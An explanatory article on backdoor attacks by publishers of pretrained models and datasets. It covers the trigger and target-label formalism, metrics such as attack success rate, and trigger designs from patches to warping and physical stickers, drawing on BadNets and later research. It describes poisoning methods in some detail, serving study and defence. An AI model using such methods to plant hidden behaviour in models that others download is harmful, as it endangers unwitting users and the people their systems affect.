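# Backdoor attacks by publishers of pretrained models and training datasets: the attacker's goal, the trigger and the target label

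## Publishers, users and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is behaviour that a machine-learning model acquires in training and shows only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might name every sign correctly in its owner's tests, but return "speed limit" for a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. The attacker chose the sticker and the wrong answer before anyone else had the model. The wrong answer is called the target label, and an input without the trigger is called a benign input.

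Few people train a large model from scratch, because it takes more labelled data and computing time than most organisations have. Instead, they build on a dataset or trained model that someone else has published. Anyone can download these files from public repositories, and on many repositories anyone can also upload them, often without showing who they are. Both datasets and models can carry backdoors.

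Research on backdoors in deep neural networks began with *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted them in image classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys later work on object detection, segmentation, video and multimodal models. Researchers have also studied backdoors in models for audio, text and graph-structured data, and in the generative models behind chatbots.

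### A traffic-sign classifier and its training

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Gu and colleagues worked with 8,612 images of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their system also located the sign in each picture, but only the classification matters here. The computer represents a picture as a long list of numbers, x. The network, f_θ, combines these numbers layer by layer and outputs one score for each class. People read the scores as probabilities, such as 0.94 for stop, 0.05 for speed limit and 0.01 for warning. The model's answer is the class with the highest score. The θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the layers, often millions of them. Designers choose the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, before training determines the weights.

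Each training example is a pair: a picture xᵢ and its label yᵢ, the class to which it supposedly belongs. A loss function L measures how far the model's output for xᵢ lies from yᵢ, and training looks for the weights that make the total loss over all the examples as small as possible:

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here "argmin" means the value of θ that gives the smallest sum. In practice, the training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the loss is low enough, without finding the exact minimum.

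This sum is calculated the same way whether a label is true or false. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker, all labelled "speed limit". Weights that return "speed limit" for those pictures give a smaller sum than weights that do not, so training moves towards them, just as it moves towards weights that pick out a red octagon. Each of these pictures is a poisoned example, meaning that an attacker has altered its input, its label or both. The unaltered pictures in the set keep the model accurate on signs without stickers. Gu and colleagues offer an intuitive picture of the result as two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that detects the sticker and overrides the first. They add that where the user has fixed the architecture, the attacker cannot add a second network and must fit both jobs into a single set of weights.

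Low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good answers on new pictures. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, the validation set, and count how many of them the finished model classifies correctly. A careful user does the same with a model from someone else and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. But a validation set of ordinary road photographs has no yellow stickers in it, so a high score is good evidence that the model can recognise signs but no evidence about what it does when a sign has a sticker. The publisher may also have supplied the validation set, since models in a repository often come with one.

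Pretraining is the first round of training, usually on a large and general dataset, and it takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on the user's own data. In the traffic-sign example, a user downloads the American classifier and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. The user widens the last layer from three outputs to five and retrains the final few layers from scratch on Swedish pictures. The earlier layers, which respond to edges, shapes and patches of colour, stay as they were. Fine-tuning therefore takes much less computation than pretraining, but a good part of the new model is still the publisher's work, including any response to stickers that the early layers may contain. Large language models are pretrained mostly on text without human labels and learn to predict the next piece of text, but here too one organisation pretrains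 the model and many others adapt it.

### The parties

Gu and colleagues considered two parties, a user who wants a model and a trainer who supplies it. For public downloads, it helps to distinguish four parties.

The publisher releases a model or dataset for others to use. On a public repository, users may know the publisher only by an account name, and a publisher is unauthenticated when nobody has verified the identity behind that name. Being unauthenticated is not a sign of malice, but a user who later finds something wrong with the file may be unable to find out who made it.

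The repository stores the files or keeps a list of them. In 2017 the most popular source of pretrained image models was the Caffe Model Zoo, a collection of 39 models for the Caffe software framework. It listed the models on a wiki page that outsiders could add to, and the weights were usually stored on other servers. Conversion scripts turned Caffe models into the formats of half a dozen other frameworks, so a single uploaded model could reach people who had never used Caffe.

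The user downloads the file and uses it to train, adapt or deploy a model. In the example, the user might be a company that makes driver-assistance systems. The deployed model also affects the driver, the passengers and anyone on the crossing. They had no part in choosing the model and cannot inspect it, and they bear most of the harm if a car fails to stop. The attacker may have no grievance against the company.

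The publisher and the attacker are not always the same person. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that dataset builders collect much of their material from anonymous and unverified sources on the web, where an outsider can leave corrupted examples for collection programs to pick up. An honest publisher can then unknowingly release a poisoned dataset, and an honest developer can train a model on it and upload the result. A malicious publisher has an easier task than an outsider because they already control the file.

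### What each side controls

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple attack through a published dataset. An attacker poisons a dataset and posts it on GitHub or Hugging Face, two popular hosting sites. A user downloads it, trains a model on it, and unknowingly builds the backdoor into the model. Later the attacker gives the deployed model an input that contains the trigger.

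An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset has no direct influence after uploading it. The user chooses the architecture, training time and settings, and may remove examples or add others. The attacker therefore has to prepare poisoned examples that will work under choices the user has not yet made. The user has all the poisoned images and could in principle find the attack by inspecting them, but datasets are large and the user does not know what to look for.

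The publisher of a pretrained model collected the data, chose the architecture and ran the training, and may have changed weights by hand afterwards. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to change the training procedure in any way, including by setting the weights directly. The user receives a file of weights. A description of the training data, or even the data itself, may come with it, but the user cannot easily confirm that the publisher trained the model on that data.

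The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) has a table of these powers. The version below includes the two cases that involve a public download and omits a third, in which the user sends data to a rented training service.

| | Published dataset: attacker | Published dataset: user | Published model: attacker | Published model: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Controls | Controls | Controls | No control |
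| Training procedure | No control | Controls | Controls | No control |
| The model itself | No control | Controls | Controls | Partial control |
| Processing of inputs after deployment | No control | Controls | No control | Controls |

"Partial control" covers two situations. A user who has the weights can fine-tune or edit them, but a user who reaches the model only through the publisher's online interface cannot change anything inside it. The two "no control" entries in the last column refer to the original training. Users do any later fine-tuning themselves, on their own data.

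The bottom row needs a qualification. The user decides what happens to a picture between the camera and the classifier, and can resize, filter or refuse it. The attacker can't control any of this, but the attack does nothing until a trigger appears in front of the camera. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that needs control over both training data and test data. In the example, the attacker controls test data by putting a sticker on a stop sign. Some attackers don't need to do even that, because a trigger may be something that already occurs in the world, such as a car of a certain colour.

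Li and colleagues conclude from the table that a model publisher can also use an attack that works through a dataset, by poisoning their own training set. A method for examining finished models, made for people who download them, also works for users who train on a downloaded dataset, since they end up with a finished model too.

### Adversarial examples, general poisoning and infected files

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. It is easy to confuse with a backdoor attack because both can have the same visible effect, such as a car failing to stop at a stop sign with a sticker on it. Gu and colleagues mention another team that found sticker patterns that made an honestly trained network misread stop signs. That team had to take the network as it was and search for a pattern that fooled it. An attacker with a backdoor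 picks the pattern first and then trains the model to respond to it, and so can choose something inconspicuous.

As Li and colleagues describe it, an attacker computing an adversarial example usually has to query the finished model many times or use its internal gradients, while a backdoor attacker has to influence the training but afterwards only has to apply a known trigger. The two attacks are most alike in the case of universal adversarial perturbations, which are single alterations that fool a model that nobody has tampered with on many different pictures. Such a perturbation behaves much like a trigger, and the difference is whether somebody put the weakness in the model. Gu and colleagues call adversarial inputs bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed those bugs, reasoning that neural networks are meant to recognise properties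 of an input and treat them specially.

Poisoning is the wider term for tampering with training, and much of it involves no trigger. Some attackers just want the model to perform badly. To sabotage a spam filter, they can send spam full of words from ordinary correspondence, so that the retrained filter starts to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and note that the usual performance measures tend to expose it, because accuracy falls across the board. A backdoor attacker wants those measures to stay high. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as one person's photograph in a face-recognition system. Like a backdoor, it leaves overall accuracy unchanged, but it needs no trigger. Goldblum and colleagues class it as a training-only attack because the attacker never has to alter an input after deployment.

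The literature uses the terms "backdoor" and "poisoning" inconsistently. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor attacks as a type of poisoning, whereas Li and colleagues treat data poisoning as a separate but related subject. It is probably clearest to think of poisoning as one way to make a backdoor. It is the most common way, but a publisher can also make one without poisoned examples by editing the model's weights directly.

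A learned backdoor can also be confused with ordinary malware. A hostile publisher may be able to put program code in a model file, where it runs when the user's computer opens the file. Such code could steal passwords or delete data even if the user never classifies a sign. A learned backdoor consists only of weights, stored in the same places and format as an honest model's weights, and its only effect is a wrong output. Vassilev and colleagues write that scanning a file for known vulnerabilities deals with some of the risks of using other people's models, but that finding what a poisoned model has learned calls for different methods. Their term "model poisoning" covers both malicious code from a supplier and pretrained models with backdoors, so it helps to check which one an author means.

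A few attacks fall in between. Li and colleagues describe some in which the attacker adds a module to the network that detects the trigger and takes over the output. A user who knows the expected architecture might notice the extra module, whereas a backdoor in the weights alone doesn't change the architecture.

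## What the attacker wants the model to do, and how success is measured

Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, write the attacker's goal as a pair of equations, one for benign inputs and one for triggered ones. For an input x whose true label is y, they are:

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = η(y)

The trigger function T takes a benign input and returns it with the trigger added. For example, it might paste a yellow square onto a photograph of a stop sign. The target labelling function η (eta) takes the true label y and returns the label the attacker wants. In the simplest case, which researchers call all-to-one, η returns the same target label for every y, but an attacker can also make the target depend on y.

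The same model must satisfy both equations. An honestly trained classifier satisfies only the first. Labeling every picture "speed limit" would satisfy the second, but would make the classifier too inaccurate for anyone to use. Gu and colleagues also require the answer to a triggered input to differ from the one an honestly trained model would give, because the attacker gains nothing by tampering if such a model would already label a stop sign with the yellow square "speed limit".

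No real model meets these conditions on every input, so the survey by Li and colleagues restates them as rates of failure. The standard risk R_s is the chance that the model misclassifies a benign input. The backdoor risk R_b is the chance that a triggered input fails to get its target label, and the perceivable risk R_p is the chance that a person or a program can recognise a poisoned input as malicious. The attacker tries to make this sum small:

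R_s + λ₁R_b + λ₂R_p

The first term covers the unaltered training examples and the other two cover the poisoned ones. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ express how much the attacker cares about each aim. If λ₂ is zero and λ₁ is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of unaltered ones, every training example counts equally. The sum is then the ordinary training objective on a mixed dataset, except that it differs by a constant factor and uses a smooth loss instead of a count of errors.

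### Passing the user's accuracy test

Gu and colleagues turn the user's accuracy check into a formal test. In their main scenario, the user pays someone else to train a model and accepts it only if its accuracy A on a validation set reaches a threshold a*:

A(f_θ, D_valid) ≥ a*

The threshold might come from the user's knowledge of the field, from a simpler model trained in-house, or from a contract with the trainer.

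The attacker does not have the user's validation images, so the model has to be accurate on benign inputs in general. The attacker can estimate the user's score by testing the model on labelled images held back from training, and the two scores should be close if the images are similar. When a model is right about 90% of the time, its score on 1,000 randomly chosen images typically varies by about one percentage point. A five-point drop in accuracy caused by the backdoor may well make the model fail the user's test, but a half-point drop is hard to notice, especially as the user seldom has a clean version of the same model for comparison.

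Clean validation tests only the first condition. Suppose that a proportion p of ordinary inputs happens to contain the trigger. If the user draws n validation inputs independently, the probability that at least one of them contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a pattern appears in one in a billion images, a validation set of 10,000 images has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. The user would need roughly 700 million images for a 50% chance. In their experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in the bottom right corner after checking that this corner was dark in all the unaltered images, so none of those images contained the trigger.

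Some triggers are common enough to appear in validation data. If one image in a thousand contains a car of the attacker's chosen colour, a set of 10,000 will contain about ten. Ten wrong answers lower the accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, so to discover the backdoor the user would have to look at the individual mistakes and notice what they had in common.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, build a backdoor from a digital signature scheme, a cryptographic tool that lets the holder of a secret key prove that a message is theirs. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This guarantee holds only against people who test the model by feeding it inputs. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent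 Space*, point out that someone who inspects the weights can easily find the signature-checking logic.

### Targeted, untargeted and secondary goals

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, and the second condition becomes f(T(x)) ≠ y. The difference can matter a lot in practice. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may drive into a junction, while one that mistakes it for a warning sign might at least slow down.

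Systems that locate objects as well as name them can fail in more ways than systems that only name them. *DETOUR* (2026), a study of backdoors in object detection, measures success separately for several of these failures. The trigger may make the detector give an object the wrong name, miss every object of one class, miss everything in the picture or report an object that isn't there.

Attackers usually have goals beyond the two conditions above. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) groups those two conditions under effectiveness and adds two more goals, stealthiness and sustainability. Stealthiness means that the trigger is inconspicuous and the poisoning rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned) is low. Sustainability means that the backdoor still works after the user has applied common defences.

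A low poisoning rate matters most to an attacker who publishes a dataset, because users never see the training images when a publisher releases only weights. In either case, a conspicuous trigger may attract attention after deployment.

The attacker's goals can also conflict. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Without a defence, higher poisoning rates generally made attacks more successful. When the defender fine-tuned the model on a small clean dataset, success first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean examples less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. In the case they examined, the model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%.

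### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers usually report two figures, one for each condition. Clean accuracy is the share of benign test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, not already of the target class, that receive the target label. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the formula for an all-to-one attack with target label y_t:

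ASR = |{x ∈ D_nt : f(T(x)) = y_t}| / |D_nt|

D_nt is the set of test inputs whose true class is not the target, and vertical bars around a set mean the number of items in it. *BITE* (2022), a paper on backdoors in text classifiers, uses the same rule.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten classes of equal size, one of which is the target. The researcher excludes the 1,000 images of the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the model gives the target label to 8,730 of them, the attack success rate is 8,730 / 9,000, or 97%.

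Suppose the researcher forgets to remove the target class. Its 1,000 images should get the target label anyway, and if they all do, the measured success rate becomes 9,730 / 10,000, or 97.3%. The error is small here, but it grows as the attack gets weaker. A true rate of 50% is measured as 55%, and a trigger with no effect appears to work 10% of the time. In general, with K classes of equal size and a true rate of a, the measured rate is a + (1 − a)/K. For a spam filter with two classes of equal size, a trigger with no effect would score 50%.

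Published definitions of the attack success rate do not always make clear whether inputs from the target class are excluded. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) define the rate as the percentage of backdoor inputs that get the target label, without excluding the target class. They do exclude it from a second measure, in which they apply a wrong trigger and hope for a success rate of 0%.

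*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that triggers had success rates of about 10%, 1% and 0.5% on honest models for datasets with 10, 100 and 200 classes, and describes this as random chance. But the honest ten-class models were 79% and 88% accurate, so if the trigger had no effect, they would misclassify only about 1% to 2% of the other classes' images as any one class on average. The 10% figure therefore probably includes images that already belonged to the target class.

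A triggered input can also get a wrong label that is not the target. Wu and colleagues use a third figure, robust accuracy, for the share of triggered inputs that still get their correct label. Attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%. In the example, if the model classifies 180 of the remaining 270 images correctly and puts 90 in some third class, robust accuracy is 2%. An untargeted attack with the same results would have a success rate of 98%. Robust accuracy also helps in judging defences, because a model that no longer gives the target label may still give another wrong one. Wu and colleagues found that defences restored the correct label less completely on datasets with more classes.

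Attack success rate and clean accuracy each mean little without the other. For example, a defender can bring the attack success rate down to zero by wrecking the model. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences. Among those at AI conferences, about 65% reported attack success rate and only about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. When they ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a dataset with 1,000 classes, several left the model with almost no clean accuracy. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were.

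### What an honest model does with the same trigger

An attack success rate of 97% does not by itself show how much the backdoor contributed, because a large sticker may hide part of the sign and some classes look alike even without a sticker. Researchers can account for this by training another model in the same way on clean data and testing it on the same triggered inputs. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) calls the clean model's rate the "ASR-Baseline".

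Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show why different attacks need different baselines. They studied an attack that makes a model label images of one class as another, and counted only triggered images from the first class. A model without the backdoor labelled 0.1% of the triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats. A defence that lowers the dog-to-cat rate to 6% has therefore removed the attack's whole effect on that rate, while a truck-to-deer rate of 6% would mean that part of the backdoor still worked.

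The baseline can be much higher when the attacker computes the trigger to push images towards the target class. Eggen and colleagues made such triggers and also altered the weights of the model's last layer. They compared honest and backdoored models on the same triggered images, for 16 combinations of model, dataset and pair of classes. In one test on blood cells, the honest model gave the target label 19% of the time and the backdoored model 96%, so the altered weights made a large difference. In a test on tissue images, the rates were 96% and 100%. Almost all of that success came from the trigger, which worked as an adversarial example even on the honest model. For cars labelled as trucks, the rates were 91% and 95%, with overlapping margins of error.

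A pattern that reliably changes a downloaded model's answers does not prove that the publisher tampered with the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes such patterns in honestly trained image and text models, and attributes them to problems in how people build datasets and train on them. Comparing the downloaded model with an honestly trained one would help settle the matter, but the user often lacks the publisher's training data or the computing power to train one.

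### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network without a backdoor had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and it classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. They tried two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels.

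They poisoned the training set by adding copies of randomly chosen images, with the trigger inserted and the attacker's labels attached. They then retrained the network without changing its architecture. In some runs they had to adjust training settings, such as the step size, before the training error would settle, which an attacker who only publishes a dataset can't do.

With the single-pixel trigger, Gu and colleagues ran a separate attack for every ordered pair of different digits, 90 in all. One attack, for example, aimed to make the network classify a triggered 1 as a 5. Error on clean digits ranged from 0.45% to 0.67% across the 90 networks, against 0.5% for a network without a backdoor. In every attack, at least 99.91% of triggered digits got the target label. Gu and colleagues measured these rates on images the attacker had not seen, as the acceptance test requires.

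They also varied the share of triggered images in the training set (10%, 33% and 50%). A larger share made the backdoor more reliable and the network slightly worse on clean digits, but the attack already worked at 10%. In networks trained to label each triggered digit as the next one up, they found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

MNIST is an easy test for an attacker because the digits are small and centred, and the trigger always appears in the same place on a dark background. Traffic signs vary in size, position and angle, and the trigger varies with them.

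### American traffic signs

In the traffic-sign experiment, Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted the triggers digitally onto signs in the training images, scaling them to the size of the sign but not correcting for the viewing angle. They trained one set of models to classify stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

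| | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean accuracy, warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Gu and colleagues write in their introduction that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%, which is true of the yellow square but not of the bomb, where the average fell by 2.9 percentage points. A user who required at least 89% average accuracy on clean images would have accepted the yellow-square and flower models and rejected the bomb model. The average also hides a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, in all three models.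 The drop was 12 percentage points for the bomb model. A user who checked each class separately would have been more likely to notice a problem.

Gu and colleagues trained a second set of models to give triggered signs a random wrong label, which is an untargeted attack. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy was 1.3% on triggered signs and 86.4% on clean ones. For this attack, they also tested the model without the backdoor on triggered signs, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The square alone therefore lowers accuracy by eight points, and the backdoor causes most of the remaining drop.

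They reported no control for the targeted attack, but this one helps to interpret it. The honest model still recognised 81.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square, so it cannot have read more than 18.7% of them as speed limits. The backdoored model misread them this way 90.3% of the time, so the backdoor added at least about 70 percentage points.

Finally, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. They present this as the first demonstration of a backdoor attack in the physical world. It shows that a model trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a real piece of paper. But they tested only one sign, so the result doesn't give a success rate for other distances, angles or lighting, and they did not report how the honest model classified the same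 photograph.

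## How a trigger is put into an input

Adding a trigger to a picture means changing some of the numbers in the list x. A colour picture has three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, usually from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). The trigger function T determines which numbers change and by how much. Attackers usually apply the same T to the poisoned training examples and to the inputs that they want the deployed model to get wrong.

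### Patches and blending

The simplest trigger is a patch, which covers a small part of the picture:

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

The pattern δ is an image of the same size as x, the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the original pixel where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. In the basic version, m and δ are the same for every image, so the same small square appears in the same corner each time.

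A 3×3 patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 picture, or 0.9%. Li and colleagues (2020) compared their sample-specific triggers with a 20×20 white square on 224×224 pictures, which covers 0.8%. Much larger patches are a poor test of a backdoor. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) examined digit classifiers with patches of up to 10×10 pixels in a 28×28 image, or 13% of it. A patch that size can cover the digit, and they found some that made even models without a backdoor misclassify images nearly every time.

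Blending mixes the pattern into the picture:

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αδ

The number α sets the strength of the pattern. If a pixel has the value 200 and the pattern has 50 there, α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. This is the patch formula with every entry of the mask equal to α. The pattern stays fixed, and a person would see a faint copy of it over the picture.

The pixel changes by α(δ − x), which is −15 in this example, so the size of the change depends on both the picture and the pattern. A white pattern at α = 0.1 brightens a black pixel by about 25 and leaves a white pixel unchanged. Li and colleagues also tried blending their white square and found it still quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds.

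### Added noise and warping

An attacker can also add a pattern δ of small positive and negative numbers to the pixel values of a picture x, so that T(x) = x + δ. The attacker then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 255 to 255. Apart from this adjustment, every picture changes by the same amounts. A person would see a slight grain or no difference.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, write the formula as x + αδ, where the entries of δ lie between −1 and 1 and α is the largest change allowed. They looked for the fixed pattern that would stand out most from the natural variation between pictures. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. Under a simple model of that tendency, the best pattern is a checkerboard that makes pixels alternately slightly brighter and darker. This pattern is statistically unusual even when too faint for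 people to notice.

Researchers often express the strength of such changes as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. They average the squared changes over all the pixel values to get the mean squared error, MSE, and compare it with the square of the highest possible value:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR means the two pictures are more similar. Noise with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 has an MSE of 25. Since 65,025 / 25 = 2,601, its PSNR is about 34 dB. A checkerboard that changes every value by 10 has an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of about 28 dB.

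Warping adds no pattern at all. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the picture slightly:

T(x) = W(x, M)

The function W fills each pixel of the new picture with the value from the place in the old picture that the warping field M gives for that pixel. To make M, Nguyen and Tran chose random shifts at the points of a coarse grid, scaled them to the desired strength and interpolated smoothly between them. A 4×4 grid needs only 32 random numbers, a horizontal and a vertical shift for each point. The same field is used for every picture.

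If a pixel takes its value from halfway between two neighbours with the values 200 and 50, its new value is 125. If both neighbours have the value 200, it is still 200. Warping therefore changes edges but barely changes plain areas, and a person might notice that a round sign is not quite round.

Nguyen and Tran found that models trained on warped pictures tended to learn pixel-level traces left by the warping instead of the warp itself, so they added pictures with other random warps and correct labels to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the model then gave the target label to 99.6% of pictures with the chosen warp. It correctly classified 93.6% of pictures with other warps and 94.2% of unaltered pictures.

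### A different pattern in each image

Li and colleagues used a neural network, called an encoder, to hide a short string of text in each picture. The string might be the name of the target label. With E for the encoder and s for the string, the trigger function is

T(x) = E(x, s)

The encoder was trained together with a second network, the decoder, which learned to recover the string from the altered picture. The training penalised both visible changes and mistakes in the recovered string. The encoder and the string stay fixed, but the noise the encoder adds is different for each picture. The altered pictures still look natural to a person.

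With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on ImageNet photographs from 200 classes and 100% of the time on the faces of 100 people. Li and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if every picture gets a different trigger. Blending is not sample-specific because it always uses the same pattern δ, even though the resulting pixel changes vary between pictures.

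A fixed trigger is easy for a model to learn and for people to reuse. Anyone who has seen the yellow square can put another one on a stop sign. With an input-dependent trigger, the secret is the function T, so a copy of one triggered picture may be of little use. Li and colleagues tested this by adding the noise computed for one picture to another. On ImageNet, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%. On faces it fell only to 98.1%, perhaps because faces have similar features, which made the noise work almost like a fixed trigger.

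An encoder trained only on faces could be reused to make triggers for ImageNet images, and these worked 99.4% of the time. The attacks also succeeded when the triggers were added to random noise.

Input-dependent triggers can hinder defenders who try to reconstruct one pattern that works on every input. But Popovic and colleagues point out that the process for generating the triggers is still fixed. They also found that models learn a fixed trigger as a by-product. In models trained with a different noise pattern for each picture, they searched for a single pattern that worked on every picture. The patterns they found had an average smoothed attack success rate of 75% on CIFAR-10 and 93% on traffic signs, compared with 16% and 10% in models without a backdoor.

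Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a common signal inside a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into tiles and passes information between them. They knew the trigger, so they could compare the network's internal activity with and without it and average the differences. They then changed the weights so that the network could no longer produce this average difference. Across 33 models, the mean attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

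Some of the models had fixed triggers and others had input-dependent ones, which suggests that a network can turn many different patterns into much the same internal signal. But it does so at different stages for the two kinds of trigger. Adding the average difference to every tile in the earliest layers set off the backdoor for fixed triggers but worked less well for input-dependent ones.

### Measuring visibility

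PSNR is an average over the whole picture, so it can be a poor guide to what people notice. Changing nine pixels of a 32×32 picture by 53 levels each gives the same 34 dB as noise with a standard deviation of 5 everywhere. Li and colleagues report these figures for ImageNet:

| Trigger | Attack success rate (%) | PSNR (dB) | Largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 99.7 | 25.6 | 236 |
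| White square, blended at α = 0.1 | 95.8 | 45.8 | 23 |
| Encoder | 99.5 | 27.2 | 83 |

The blended square has by far the best PSNR, although Li and colleagues could easily see it. The 20 dB gap between the first two rows follows from the PSNR formula, because blending at α = 0.1 makes each change a tenth as large and each squared change a hundredth as large. The gap would be the same for a pattern of any shape.

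The structural similarity index, SSIM, is meant to be closer to human vision. For two pictures x and y, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a picture's average brightness, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast) and σₓᵧ measures how much the two pictures vary together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by a number near zero. Two identical pictures have a score of 1.

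PSNR and SSIM can rank triggers in opposite orders. In the CIFAR-10 results of *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025), warping has a PSNR of 30.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.77. A trigger that reduces the number of colour levels has a worse PSNR, 20.1 dB, but a better SSIM, 0.92.

A trigger that depends on the input can still be visible. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues measured a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.49 for patch, blended and warped triggers, but below 0.03 for an attack in which a network generates a new pattern for each picture. The distortions from that attack were perceptible.

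Nguyen and Tran tested directly whether people notice triggers. They explained the attacks to 40 people, then showed them pictures of traffic signs, half of which had triggers. The participants took 38.6% of the warped signs for genuine, against 8.7% of those with patches and 1.4% of the blended ones. Random guessing would give 50%, so they detected even the warped signs better than chance. Someone looking through a downloaded dataset without that explanation would probably miss more.

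Fainter triggers can be less effective. *IU* (2026) reports a high success rate at 28 dB, where the trigger was minimally visible, and lower rates at 32 and 34 dB.

A trigger that people cannot see may still be detectable by a program. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) tested a trigger that people could distinguish from a benign picture no better than chance. A simple detector that measured how much fine and coarse detail each picture contained was right 71% of the time, but it had been trained on examples of that trigger and did much worse on other triggers.

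### Physical triggers

A physical trigger is a real object in front of the camera, such as a sticker or a pair of sunglasses. The attacker does not have to edit the picture, but cannot control exactly how the trigger will look in it. Shade darkens a sticker, and a square sticker looks narrower from an angle. A sticker that is 50 pixels wide from 5 metres away is about 5 pixels wide from 50 metres.

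Cropping can remove all or part of a trigger. If a 3×3 patch sits in the corner of a 32×32 picture, cropping to the central 28×28 pixels leaves one of the patch's nine pixels. A sticker on a sign is more likely to survive cropping, because software that cuts out the sign will usually keep the sticker.

Dao, Doan and Wong (2026), in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, compared two ways of preparing a model for a physical trigger. They either pasted a digital image of the object into training pictures or used photographs of the real object, and gave the pictures the target label in both cases. The poisoned pictures made up less than 0.3% of the training set. They then tested the models on photographs of people or cats with the real object. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, after fine-tuning of the whole network:

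| Trigger | Trained on pasted images | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17.3 | 99.5 |
| Fake beard | 59.5 | 100.0 |
| Tennis ball | 26.6 | 73.0 |
| Phone | 1.2 | 56.4 |

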